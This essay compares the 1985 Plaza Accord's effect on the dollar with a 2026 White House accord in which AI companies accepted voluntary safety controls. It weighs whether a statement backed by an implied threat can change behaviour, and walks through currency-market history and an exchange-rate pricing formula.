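# Can a joint statement backed by an implied threat change what AI developers do? A comparison with the Plaza Accord

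## The comparison and the basic ideas behind it

The Plaza Accord was an agreement among the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Five (G5): France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 22 September 1985 and declared that the US dollar ought to be worth less. Their communiqué, or agreed public statement, had eighteen numbered paragraphs and five attached statements of national policy. The main announcement came in the last numbered paragraph, where the G5 (1985) called "some further orderly appreciation of the main non-dollar currencies" desirable and offered to cooperate more closely in encouraging it. Frankel's *The Plaza Accord 30 Years Later* reports that the dollar fell about 4 percent against a weighted average of other currencies on the Monday after the meeting.

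On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact with President Trump at the White House. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing" over their own work. Trump called the pact "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

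In both cases, powerful people signed a brief public text and left unspoken what would happen to anyone who ignored it. An implied threat is a penalty or action that a statement hints at without naming its size, trigger or date. If a short statement backed by such a threat could move the price of the world's main currency, perhaps one could also influence the companies that build advanced AI, with far less trouble than passing a law. This depends on whether such a statement changes what people do and, if it does, whether the change lasts when no further action follows. On the first question, economists dispute a common account of the Plaza Accord, in which words alone pushed the dollar down. On the second, the same account has the effect later wearing off, which also needs checking.

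The governments that signed the Plaza Accord in 1985 hoped to change the behaviour of currency traders, who were not signatories, but in 2026 the companies whose behaviour was at issue signed the statement themselves.

### Exchange rates and intervention

An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another, such as the number of yen it takes to buy a dollar. The dollar has floated since 1973, which means that banks, investment funds, importers and exporters set its price by trading with one another, and no official fixes it. When people want to sell more dollars than others want to buy at the current rate, the dollar falls until the two amounts match. Frankel puts turnover in the world currency market at several trillion dollars a day, much more than governments are usually willing to trade.

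Economists use the word fundamentals for the underlying conditions, such as interest rates and trade balances, that they think determine an exchange rate over time. In the early 1980s, for example, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, kept money tight to bring down inflation while the Reagan administration cut taxes and raised spending. Long-term US interest rates rose, foreign investors bought dollars to earn those rates, and the dollar rose. Frankel finds that this explains the dollar's climb well up to 1984 but poorly in its final, fastest stretch, when the gap between American and foreign interest rates was already narrowing. The G5 ministers also thought the market had mispriced currencies, writing that "exchange rates should better reflect fundamental economic conditions than has been the case".

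Governments can also trade currencies. When a government or central bank does so to move an exchange rate, it is called foreign exchange intervention. Suppose the American authorities want a weaker dollar and buy a billion dollars' worth of German marks. The dollars they pay go into the accounts that commercial banks hold at the Federal Reserve. The banks now have a billion dollars more to lend, so short-term interest rates tend to fall. The Federal Reserve can prevent this by selling a billion dollars of government bonds, which takes the dollars back out of the banks. This offsetting sale is called sterilisation. After both steps, the money supply and interest rates are back where they started, and the only remaining change is that private investors hold a billion dollars more in American bonds and a billion dollars less in marks.

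Most intervention by the large economies is sterilised because their central banks set interest rates to suit inflation and employment at home and do not want currency operations to shift those rates. Frankel reports that the participants at the Plaza apparently talked little about whether monetary policy would need to change, and infers that the dollar sales they agreed on were probably sterilised.

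That inference makes 1985 puzzling. Two years before, leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies had received an expert study of intervention, the Jurgensen Report. Its basic argument, in Frankel's summary, was that sterilised intervention has no lasting effect and unsterilised intervention is just another kind of monetary policy. Anyone who accepts this has to look beyond the dollar sales to explain a lasting fall in the dollar. The cause could be an actual change in interest rates and budgets, or a change in what traders expected governments to do.

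### Frontier developers and the conduct at stake

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among "the most capable models under development today" (*More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete to build such models. Nvidia also signed the 2026 accord, but its main business is selling the chips that others use for training. The standard is relative, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the group.

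A trader who hears a statement about the dollar has a fairly simple choice between holding dollars and selling them. An AI company that hears a statement about safety can respond in many ways, some far more burdensome than others. It can publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing one takes mostly staff time. Hiring an outside auditor is more burdensome, if only because the auditor may find something embarrassing. Holding back a finished model for further tests means losing revenue and risking that a rival releases first. Limiting training itself is the most burdensome, since the company gives up capabilities it could have sold the next year.

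Companies can comply with the accord without giving up much. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these has to slow a company down, though an auditor with the power to block a release could.

How much a company loses by making the most demanding changes depends largely on whether its rivals make them too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others choose, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in the article: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But Axios also called the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure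 bet in history. So a statement that gets six companies to hire auditors is weak evidence that a similar statement could get even one of them to stop a training run.

Most agreements between AI companies and governments are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. The law doesn't require a company to make these promises, but the company may do so because it expects a law if it doesn't. When leading AI companies made a set of safety commitments in July 2023, the Biden administration announced at the same time that it was developing an executive order and meant to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the summary in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

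### Forecasts, promises, requests and threats

Credibility means different things for different kinds of statement. The Plaza communiqué alone contains a forecast, several promises, something close to a request and a veiled threat, and a listener would have had to judge each of them differently.

A forecast tells listeners what the speaker expects but doesn't commit the speaker to anything. For example, the G5 ministers expected their combined economies to grow by about 3 percent in 1985. If they had been wrong, they would have been embarrassed but would not have broken a promise. To judge a forecast, listeners can ask what the speaker knows that others don't, how earlier forecasts turned out, and whether the speaker gains from being believed.

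Statements about AI often sound like stronger commitments than they are. In a July 2026 post quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI wrote that progress might at some point be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". OpenAI named no date or threshold and said that "the world" would need to act, though the sentence is easy to read as an offer by OpenAI to slow down.

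In a promise, the speaker commits to doing something the listener wants. At the White House in 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI promised to cover the costs of their data centres' electricity and of upgrading the grid, so that household bills would not rise. A listener needs to know whether the companies can deliver, whether they will still want to when the costs come due, and what they lose by backing out. The pledge is not legally binding, so they would lose only reputation and favour with the government. Their ability to deliver may be more doubtful than their willingness. The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge to cover AI data center* cites Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an energy industry group, who doubts that new power plants can be built fast enough.

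It also matters whether anyone could tell that a promise had been broken. At the Plaza, the United States promised a deficit-reduction package for fiscal year 1986 worth over 1 percent of national output, which could be checked because it specified an amount and a year. Japan promised "flexible management of monetary policy with due attention to the yen rate", which is so vague that it is hard to think of a policy that would have broken it.

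In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement is a request, so it relies on somebody else to act. A good test of whether the signatories mean it is what they would lose if they got their way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and his company would lose a great deal in a slowdown. But the signatories give up little until Washington grants the request, and their companies can continue at full speed in the meantime. Whether the government grants it depends on the government's own reasons, and the signatures are weak evidence of those.

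A threat is a promise to do something the listener dislikes unless the listener complies. In the Plaza statement, the threat is the last line of the paragraph on the dollar, where the ministers "stand ready to cooperate more closely to encourage this". The word "intervention" does not appear, but Frankel notes that readers, at least in retrospect, took the language as support for joint intervention that was strong by the standards of such texts. To a trader holding dollars, it meant that five central banks might soon be selling them.

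Such a trader would ask whether the governments were able and willing to act. They were clearly able, since the United States can always find more dollars to sell. Their willingness was in doubt because the first Reagan administration had refused on principle to manage the exchange rate. Traders therefore learned more from the American signature than from the French one, since the French government had long favoured intervention. A trader would also ask whether complying would keep the governments from acting, because a threat that will be carried out regardless gives nobody a reason to comply.

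Unlike a promise, which has to be kept if it works, a threat that works never has to be carried out. A government with no intention of acting can therefore issue a threat as easily as one that means it, and listeners know this. This also makes the record hard to interpret afterwards. A threat that succeeded can look exactly like an empty statement that happened to precede a change, because in both cases somebody spoke, behaviour changed, and no penalty followed.

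The same statement can also be a promise to some people and a threat to others. In 2023, the Biden administration said it intended to pursue AI legislation. This was a promise to voters who wanted an AI law and a threat to any company that did not. A company that wanted a federal law, perhaps to bind its rivals, had no reason to feel threatened. The reference to "laws or regulations" in the 2026 accord can be read in the same ways.

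### The reading of Plaza as message and threat

The comparison rests on a view of the 1985 Plaza Accord put forward by Joseph Gagnon, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. In *Foreign exchange intervention since the Plaza Accord*, Gagnon (2016) credits the result mainly to the message that governments sent to financial markets about their intentions, together with the implied threat of further dollar sales, and gives less weight to the policies they carried out. This is a claim about a signalling effect, a change in behaviour or prices caused by what a statement leads people to expect. The small amount of trading that accompanied the Plaza Accord supports this claim. Governments intervened far more heavily after the Louvre Accord of 1987, when they were trying to stop the dollar's fall.

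Gagnon's chapter appears in *International Monetary Cooperation*, edited by Bergsten and Green (2016), a volume of papers from a 2015 conference on the Accord's legacy. Another contributor, John Taylor of Stanford, rejects the idea that official policy brought the dollar down. Like Martin Feldstein, who had chaired Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, he notes that the dollar peaked in February 1985 and had already lost 13 percent by the time the ministers met. On this view, the market was bringing the dollar down anyway, and people have credited the Accord with a prior trend, a change that began before the statement. An AI pact would raise the same doubt if its signatories were going to hire auditors in any case.

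Maurice Obstfeld's *The Effectiveness of Foreign Exchange Intervention* credits the realignment of exchange rates to governments' "clear shifts in patterns of monetary and fiscal policy" and concludes that sterilised intervention in itself played an unimportant role. This can be partly reconciled with Gagnon, because a statement could have worked by alerting traders to policy shifts that then happened. But it does rule out the version in which a hint is enough and nobody has to act on it, which is the most attractive version to anyone hoping to influence AI companies with little effort.

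Frankel thinks policy mattered, and he uses the name "Plaza Accord" broadly, to cover James Baker's arrival as Treasury secretary in January 1985, the meetings and public statements of that year, and especially the intervention, including heavy German dollar sales in February and March. This is reasonable as history, but it makes the Accord a poor test of what a statement can do by itself, because the statement becomes just one of the year's changes, several of which came before it.

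## What moved the dollar in 1985

When 1985 began, the dollar had been rising for more than four years. Frankel reports that the Federal Reserve's index of the dollar against other major currencies rose from 93 in September 1980 to 144 in February 1985. Between July 1980 and March 1985, the dollar gained 89 percent on the German mark but only 17 percent on the yen, according to *U.S. Foreign-Exchange-Market Intervention during the Volcker-Greenspan Era, 1981–1997* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2015).

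By the end of that climb, the dollar's price was hard to justify. Green, Papell and Prodan (2015), in *Why Was the Plaza Accord Unique?*, estimated how strong the dollar should have been at each date since 1973, based on the gap between American and foreign interest rates after inflation. Against the European currencies, the dollar was further above their estimate in March 1985 than at any other time. Their model explains little of the movement in most exchange rates, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But a currency so overvalued may fall without government action, which makes it harder to credit the Plaza Accord with the fall that followed.

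A strong dollar made American goods expensive abroad and foreign goods cheap at home, and the US trade deficit reached $112 billion in 1984. Donald Regan, the Treasury secretary, saw no need to act and took the dollar's strength as a sign of confidence in the American economy. His under secretary, Beryl Sprinkel, had announced in 1981 that the government would intervene only in "disorderly markets". He had in mind days like the one in March 1981 when a gunman shot President Reagan.

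Manufacturers who were losing sales complained to Congress. *Exchange Rate Policy* (Frankel, Bergsten and Mussa, 1994) describes two of the responses. In April 1985, Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen argued that the administration should get the authority it wanted for a new round of world trade talks only if it produced a plan for the exchange rate. A few months later, Senator Bill Bradley proposed that whenever two conditions were met, the Treasury would have to buy at least $3 billion of foreign currency over the next quarter. The current account, a broad measure of the trade balance, had to have been in deficit by more than 1.5 percent of national output for four consecutive quarters, and the dollar had to be at least 15 percent above the level that would balance the current account. Other legislators proposed trade barriers.

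### From January to the Plaza Hotel

James Baker, the White House chief of staff, swapped jobs with Treasury Secretary Regan and took over on 3 February 1985, shortly before the dollar began to fall. At his confirmation hearings in January, Baker had said that the refusal to intervene was "obviously something that should be looked at".

On 17 January, while Regan was still in office, the G5 ministers met in Washington, and Baker joined them for dinner. Their announcement was, on its face, blunter than the one they would issue at the Plaza in September. They reaffirmed a 1983 commitment to "undertake coordinated intervention in the markets as necessary", whereas the word "intervention" appears nowhere in the September communiqué, which Frankel finds surprising. But they were vaguer about their aim than they would be in September, when they named the direction they wanted the dollar to move.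 In January the G-5 (1985) said they would work toward "greater exchange market stability", and a trader could not tell from this whether they wanted the dollar lower or just steadier.

The United States intervened little in currency markets that winter. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that the American interventions were not "drive-the-dollar-down operations", and the United States bought only $659 million of foreign currency between 21 January and 1 March. The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, intervened much more. Bordo and colleagues count nineteen days on which it sold dollars, typically around $200 million, with two sales of $1.1 billion each in the last days of February. The major central banks together sold about $10 billion.

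The dollar peaked against the mark on 25 February and then fell for six months. By the end of August it had lost 19.4 percent against the mark and 9.4 percent against the yen, by Obstfeld's figures. It then started to rise again, as American economic news improved and traders stopped expecting US interest rates to fall further. By mid-September it had regained 8 percent against the mark and 3 percent against the yen.

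Obstfeld calls this rebound the catalyst for the Plaza announcement. It may have made the ministers more willing to go through with the plan, but it cannot have given them the idea, because the preparations began much earlier. Treasury officials discussed joint intervention with Japan's Ministry of Finance in June. The ministers' deputies met in secret in July and August, and settled the details in London on 15 September.

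The G5 ministers met on Sunday 22 September. Most of their communiqué is about growth, inflation, trade and debt, but the part that mattered to traders was the call for "some further orderly appreciation" of the other currencies. The ministers acknowledged with "further" that the dollar was already well below its peak, and made clear with "orderly" that they did not want it to collapse.

### The secret target and the actual sales

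The communiqué contains no figure for how far the dollar should fall. The figures were in a "non-paper", an unofficial document that David Mulford of the US Treasury drafted for the London meeting and the governments never released. The journalist Yoichi Funabashi reconstructed its contents in a 1988 book, partly from interviews with unnamed participants, and later accounts rely on him. The non-paper set a target of a 10 to 12 percent fall in the dollar over the near term, to roughly 214 to 218 yen and 2.54 to 2.59 marks. To reach it, the five governments could sell up to $18 billion over six weeks, in shares the paper specified. Once the dollar reached the target, they no longer had to intervene.

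By the end of October the United States had sold $3.2 billion and the other four governments about $5 billion, together less than half of the ceiling. Countries that had not been at the Plaza, particularly Italy, sold over $2 billion more. The total of about $10 billion was close to what central banks had sold in the winter, before the Accord, so the amount sold does little to explain why traders reacted so differently in September.

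The governments had other reasons to hold back, so the unused money does not prove that the words were enough. Volcker now worried that the dollar could go into free fall, with foreign investors selling American assets and driving up US interest rates and prices. American officials therefore sold dollars mostly when the dollar was rising, and avoided pushing it down further when it was already falling. The Germans held back because the mark was tied to other European currencies, and large purchases of marks would have strained those ties. Little more than two weeks after the meeting, when the dollar was down only about 7 percent against the mark, Bundesbank president Karl Otto Pöhl said it had fallen far enough. The Americans complained that Germany was not selling enough dollars.

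### The first six weeks

The best contemporary record is *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* (Cross, 1985), by Sam Cross, who ran currency operations at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It reports that the dollar dropped sharply on Monday 23 September before any central bank had sold dollars. Tokyo was closed for a holiday, so the first official sales were in Europe, and the dollar had already fallen against the major currencies by the time the Bundesbank acted at the afternoon fixing in Frankfurt. The Bundesbank sold only $8 million that day, according to Bordo and colleagues. The American authorities began selling later, and sold visibly.

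Cross gives three reasons for the reaction. The announcement was a surprise. The initiative had come from the United States, which traders had believed was content with a strong dollar or even welcomed it. Traders also concluded that the Federal Reserve was no longer likely to tighten monetary policy, although the money supply was growing fast. The third reason means that some of the dollar's fall on the first day was a bet on interest rates.

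Not everyone expected the lower dollar to last, and the governments had to start backing up their announcement within two days. When Tokyo reopened on Tuesday, Japanese companies and investors thought dollars had become cheap and bought so many that the market set a record for dollar-yen trading. The Bank of Japan responded with what Cross calls "massive dollar sales". After several more days of selling by the G5 central banks, traders came to believe that the governments were serious, and the pressure eased.

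Keeping the dollar down became harder from 7 October. Traders had hoped to hear of new economic policies at the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in Seoul that month, but none were announced. Some officials sounded satisfied with how far the dollar had fallen, and there were signs of faster growth in the United States. The dollar rose 3 percent against the mark between 4 and 16 October. On 16 October, the day of its strongest rebound since the announcement, the American authorities sold $797 million against marks and $67 million against yen. The dollar eased the next day, after a revision to the US growth figures disappointed traders.

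American dollar sales were concentrated in those two weeks:

| Period in 1985 | Sold against marks ($ million) | Sold against yen ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of September and first week of October | 199 | 262 |
| Two weeks from 7 October | 1,550 | 618 |
| Last two weeks of October | 87 | 483 |
| Total | 1,836 | 1,363 |

The dollar stayed firm against the yen for longer than against the European currencies, even though the Japanese government announced measures on 15 October to raise demand at home. Late that month, the Bank of Japan let short-term interest rates rise, and the dollar began another sharp fall against the yen. Many traders took the rate rise for the first in a series of coordinated interest rate moves. American, German and Japanese officials denied that they had agreed to coordinate rates, but traders went on believing it, and the dollar fell against the other currencies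 too.

By the end of October, the dollar was 13 percent below its level in the week before the meeting against the yen, between 10 and 11 percent below it against the mark, and 8 percent below it against sterling. Measuring from that week makes it look as if the plan met its target in six weeks, because the dollar had only just risen from its August low. Measured from the end of July, the dollar fell only about 5 percent on Cross's trade-weighted average. A good part of the fall after the Plaza reversed the late-summer rise.

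### Was the dollar falling anyway?

In *New Evidence on the Effects of Exchange Rate Intervention* (1986), Martin Feldstein raised the objection that the dollar was already falling before the Plaza meeting. He found that in the nine months after the meeting, it generally fell no faster than it had between the spring and the meeting. The only exception was a drop of about 4 percent immediately after the meeting, most of which lasted. John Taylor later also argued from the timing, attributing the 13 percent that the dollar had lost before the ministers met to the market.

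By a rough calculation from Obstfeld's figures, the dollar fell by about 3 percent a month against the mark from February to the end of August 1985, and by a little over 2 percent a month from the end of September to the end of 1986. Against the yen, the monthly pace rose from about 1.5 percent to about 2 percent. This fits Feldstein's finding that the yen was the only G5 currency that rose faster after the meeting than before. He gave two explanations that did not depend on intervention. Japan made a major change in monetary policy straight after the meeting, and the price of oil collapsed in early 1986, which helped the yen more than other major currencies.

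But comparing average speeds is a weak test, and Feldstein himself wrote that his evidence was not conclusive. The dollar's rebound in August and September does not show up in the averages. If the fall had ended in August and the Accord restarted it, the dollar would still have fallen at a similar speed before and after the meeting, and Feldstein's comparison would have missed the Accord's effect. The rebound may instead have been a pause in a fall that would have resumed without the Accord. The dollar's movement just before the meeting gives this some support, because it was already slipping again after an early estimate of US growth came in lower than most forecasts. But a few days of decline are not enough to settle the question.

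Frankel, by contrast, thinks policy was behind the earlier fall as well. Traders expected Baker to be more willing than Regan to bring the dollar down, and anyone who expects a currency to fall next year has a reason to sell it now. On this account, the 13 percent fall that Taylor attributes to the market was partly an early response to the same change of policy. Frankel also considers the Bundesbank's heavy dollar sales in February, which newspapers reported at the time, a likely candidate for what burst the bubble.

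The dollar did not fall when the news came out, which is a problem for the first part of this answer. Baker's remarks and the G5 announcement both date from January, and he took office at the start of February, but the dollar rose against the mark from 25 January until late February. If traders foresaw a weaker dollar under Baker, they were very slow to act on it. The reaction in September is also hard to reconcile with Frankel's explanation. If traders had been expecting the new policy since the winter, they should have learned little from the announcement, yet Cross reports that it surprised them and that they saw it as a change in the American attitude. Anticipation may explain some of the earlier fall, but it must have been far from complete.

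The timing fits the German sales better. Between the opening of trading on 26 February and the opening on 27 February, the Bundesbank sold $1.1 billion and the dollar dropped sharply. But US interest rates, which had risen briefly in February, resumed their decline relative to foreign rates in March. The large official sale and the turn in interest rates came within weeks of each other, when the Treasury secretary was new and the dollar was at its most overvalued, so we cannot tell from this one episode which of these factors mattered most.

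### The case for monetary policy

Bordo and colleagues credit the dollar's decline to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve had begun to ease in late 1984. It cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, by half a point three times, in November and December 1984 and in May 1985. The interest rate advantage of holding dollars had been shrinking since the middle of 1984. Humpage (1988) also found the decline generally consistent with fundamentals, including the US current account deficit and interest rate movements.

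They also examined each day that the United States intervened after the Plaza, and counted an intervention as successful if the dollar fell that day or rose by less than it had the day before. American purchases of marks succeeded on nine days out of fourteen, and purchases of yen on twelve out of twenty. Those rates are not much better than chance, which in their analysis of the years from 1981 to early 1985 would have produced about fourteen successes in twenty-four purchases of marks. Counting days is also a poor way to judge officials who sold dollars mainly when the dollar was rising. Their heaviest sales came on the day of its strongest rebound, and nobody knows how much further it would have risen without them.

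Bordo and colleagues still accept that the announcement caused an immediate fall in the dollar, and they think the governments' dollar sales contributed little to it. Unlike the Accord's admirers, they think traders sold dollars because they expected interest rates to move against the dollar, and that the effect was wearing off by early October because the governments were doing nothing to confirm that expectation. Feldstein, however, found that most of the initial drop persisted.

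Obstfeld notes that the gap between American and foreign interest rates did not change immediately when the announcement came out, so the dollar's fall on the first day can only have come from a change in what traders expected. Michael Mussa, in his part of the chapter by Frankel and colleagues, argues that the Federal Reserve's easing was also too small to explain why the dollar lost nearly all its earlier gains. US inflation stayed at about 4 percent in 1985 and dropped to barely 1 percent in 1986, so investors had no good reason to fear that the Federal Reserve had become less committed to controlling it. He thought either exchange rate policy or a spontaneous end to the market's enthusiasm for the dollar could explain the rest of the decline.

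Comparing the dollar's fall against the mark and the yen is the closest thing to an experiment on what moved it. The same communiqué covered both currencies, and the United States sold more dollars against marks than against yen. Yet between 20 September and 8 November the dollar fell nearly 8 percent against the mark and 14 percent against the yen. It stopped a little short of the secret target for the mark, at 2.62 marks, but went well past the one for the yen, to 205.6 yen. One obvious difference is that Japanese short-term interest rates rose sharply while German rates only drifted up. If only words or American sales had mattered, the two currencies should have moved more alike.

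The yen and the mark differed in more than interest rates. By August the dollar had fallen much less against the yen than against the mark, so it arguably had further to fall. The Bank of Japan also sold dollars heavily. Officials in the two countries talked differently too. Pöhl said he was content, while the Japanese were slower to distance themselves from the yen's rise. And the dollar fell sharply against the yen in the days after the announcement, weeks before the Bank of Japan raised rates, so higher Japanese rates can explain only the later part of the fall.

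However, the Bank of Japan may have raised rates because of the Accord. Japan's vague promise at the Plaza to manage monetary policy "with due attention to the yen rate" fairly describes what the Bank of Japan then did. If the Accord led to the rate rise, monetary policy was one of the ways the Accord worked rather than a rival explanation. If the Bank of Japan would have raised rates anyway, Bordo and colleagues are right to credit something other than the Accord. The market record cannot settle this because it shows when rates rose but not why.

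In the United States, the Accord may have delayed the monetary easing that traders expected from it. Volcker later recalled that several regional Federal Reserve banks asked for a cut in the discount rate that autumn. He and most of his colleagues resisted because the dollar was already falling fast, and easing would have sped up a decline that he wanted to keep under control. The traders who sold dollars on 23 September were right that the Federal Reserve would not tighten, but those who hoped for a quick cut had to wait until March 1986.

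Green and colleagues tried to work out which countries' promises traders had reason to believe. They used the Taylor rule, John Taylor's formula for a reasonable central bank interest rate given the state of the economy. The original rule sets the rate at 1 percent, plus one and a half times inflation, plus half the output gap, the percentage by which national output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 4 percent and no output gap, for example, the rule gives 7 percent. If a central bank's rate is above what the rule gives, the bank has room to cut, and its government is easier to believe when it says it wants a weaker currency.

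By this measure, selling dollars in the third quarter of 1985 was consistent with the likely direction of American monetary policy. It was also consistent with the gap between the interest rate the Taylor rule gave for the United States and the rates it gave for Germany and Japan, but not with German or Japanese policy taken alone. The paper concludes that the Accord's effect came mainly from the major shift in American policy, which agrees with Cross's observation that traders cared most about the change in Washington. The yen fits this conclusion less well, because a Japanese rate rise that the rule did not call for seems to have pushed the dollar down further. Economists have also warned that the rule gives unreliable results for Japan.

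Green and colleagues mention the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a law to reduce the federal budget deficit, as another possible cause. Congress was passing it in the same months, and it took effect in December. Large deficits had helped push up American interest rates and the dollar, so the prospect of smaller ones may have helped bring the dollar down.

The statement itself lowered the dollar by about 4 percent in a day, before any official sale large enough to matter. The record doesn't support a broader claim, because central banks were selling dollars by Monday afternoon and continued for weeks, so the later effects of the statement can't be separated from those of the sales. The closest thing to a test came in early October, when the sales continued but no new policies appeared, and the dollar went back up. Even then, better news about the American economy was also pushing it up.

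### The threat that worked on the governments

The Reagan administration, like currency traders, was under threat in 1985. It had refused to act on the dollar for four years, then reversed itself within months. Frankel, writing in 1994, called the threat of protectionism in Congress "certainly one of the major motivations" for the reversal that led to the Plaza Accord. He also counted Bradley's bill as a factor, because the Treasury did not want Congress telling it when to intervene.

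The communiqué supports him. The ministers wrote that the American deficit was adding to protectionist pressures, which could end in "mutually destructive retaliation". They agreed that resisting those pressures was essential, and the American, British, French and German governments each repeated the promise in their own policy statements. The threat probably influenced the other governments too, especially Japan's. American manufacturers directed much of their anger at Japan, and the Japanese government must have preferred a stronger yen to American tariffs.

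But pressure from Congress was not enough by itself. Regan had faced a milder version of it in 1983 and responded with talks on opening Japan's financial markets, which he hoped would raise the yen without intervention. They had little effect. The Plaza Accord also required a more pragmatic Treasury secretary, a larger deficit and a more determined Congress. Anderson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, suggested at the time that economic conditions had also changed since 1983, altering the risks of a strong dollar. Because all of these changed between 1983 and 1985, it is hard to say how much Congress achieved.

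The threat from Congress was also much more definite than the one in the communiqué. Bradley's bill specified a trigger, an amount and a deadline, so the Treasury could work out exactly what it stood to lose. The communiqué gave traders on 23 September only an offer to cooperate when helpful. The governments also needed the dollar to fall more than they needed to be the cause. Baker got the political credit when the dollar fell and Congress held off on trade barriers, and he would have got it even if Feldstein was right that the dollar was coming down anyway. Some members of Congress still wanted more, and in December 1985, with the dollar well down, the House Banking Committee passed a bill that would have made the Treasury secretary report to Congress on exchange rates twice a year.

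## How an official statement changes an exchange rate

A currency can fall before any central bank sells it, as the dollar did in September 1985. This happens because the people who trade it in large amounts mostly hold it as an investment, so what they will pay for it today depends on what they expect it to be worth later.

A German investor can deposit money for a year in dollars or in marks. The dollar deposit earns interest, but its value in marks also rises or falls with the dollar. Klein and Rosengren, in a 1991 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, start from interest parity, the condition that investors must expect the same return from both deposits, counted in the same currency. Otherwise they would all move to the better one. If a statement convinces investors that the dollar will be worth 10 percent less in a year than they had thought, and interest rates have not changed,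 they will expect a lower return from dollar deposits than from mark deposits at today's exchange rate. The expected returns become equal again only if the dollar falls by 10 percent now.

An official statement can change an exchange rate with very little trading. A bank that deals in currencies quotes a price at which it will buy dollars, and its traders lower that price as soon as they read a statement calling for a weaker dollar. If they waited, they would be buying dollars at the old price from people who had read the statement sooner.

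### The pricing formula

The exchange rate in a year will itself depend on what people then expect of the following year, and so on. Several standard theories of exchange rates handle this with the same kind of equation, as Engel and West (2004) show in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*. In simplified form it is:

s(t) = (1 − β)f(t) + βE[s(t+1)]

- s(t) is the exchange rate in month t, here the price of a mark in dollars, so a rise in s means a weaker dollar. Economists measure it in logarithms, so that a change of 0.10 is roughly 10 percent.
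- f(t) stands for the fundamentals in month t, such as money supplies and national incomes, combined into one number on the same scale. If everyone expected fundamentals to stay the same forever, s would equal f.
- E[s(t+1)] is the exchange rate that traders expect for next month, on average, given what they know now.
- β is a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight of the expected future rate in today's rate, and 1 − β is the weight of present conditions.

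Next month's rate follows the same equation, so we can replace s(t+1) with (1 − β)f(t+1) + βE[s(t+2)], then do the same for s(t+2), and carry on. The result is:

s(t) = (1 − β) × {f(t) + βE[f(t+1)] + β²E[f(t+2)] + β³E[f(t+3)] + …}

Today's exchange rate is therefore a weighted sum of current fundamentals and those that traders expect in the future. The weights add up to one, and each month's weight is β times the previous month's. If β is 0.97, the current month has a weight of only 3 percent, the first twelve months together have about 31 percent, and all later months have 69 percent. A statement can therefore move the exchange rate a long way without changing current fundamentals, by changing what traders expect.

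The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose β is 0.97 a month and traders have been expecting fundamentals to stay as they are. Governments then announce that they want a weaker dollar. Traders now see a 0.6 probability of a lasting 10 percent change in fundamentals, starting in twelve months, and a 0.4 probability of no change. On average, they expect a change of 6 percent from month 12 onward. Those months have a combined weight of 0.97 to the power of 12, or about 0.694, so the dollar falls at once by 0.694 × 6, or about 4.2 percent, a year before any policy has changed.

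The size of the dollar's immediate fall depends heavily on how long traders expect the new conditions to last. If they expected the change to reverse after a year, the immediate fall would be only about 1.3 percent. A higher β makes the fall larger, because expected future conditions then count for more. Engel and West consider values of 0.97 to 0.98 plausible for a quarter, not a month, and with those values the dollar would fall by 5.3 to 5.5 percent.

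The dollar falls 4.2 percent because traders are weighing two possible outcomes, and it will not stay at that level under either. If traders learn nothing more, the dollar slips gradually as the date approaches, until it is down about 5.8 percent with a month to go. Then either the change happens and the dollar ends up 10 percent below where it started, or it does not and the dollar returns to its old level.

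The result in this example is close to the dollar's actual fall on the Monday after the Plaza meeting, but we cannot infer that traders in 1985 put the odds at 0.6. They would have moved the price by about the same amount if they had been certain of a smaller change, 5 percent in seven months, so we cannot work out the odds from the size of a price move alone.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula is more useful for explaining exchange rates than for forecasting them. In 1983, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the leading models generally forecast exchange rates less accurately than the assumption that the rate would not change. Engel and West show that the formula is consistent with this failure. If β is close to one and changes in fundamentals tend to last, nearly all movement in the exchange rate comes from news, which nobody can forecast.

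Engel and West therefore tested for a link in the other direction. If traders look ahead, today's exchange rate should help predict later fundamentals. Using quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 on the dollar against the currencies of the six other G7 countries, they found this link in 12 of 36 tests, where chance alone would have produced three or four. They describe this as "not particularly strong evidence". Interest parity has done worse. In Obstfeld's tests on the mark, the yen and the pound from the mid-1970s to 1986, the gap between interest rates tended to predict the wrong direction for the exchange rate's next move. Investors who expect a currency to fall still have a reason to sell it, so the argument still holds for the direction of the change, but precise figures like 4.2 percent don't deserve much confidence.

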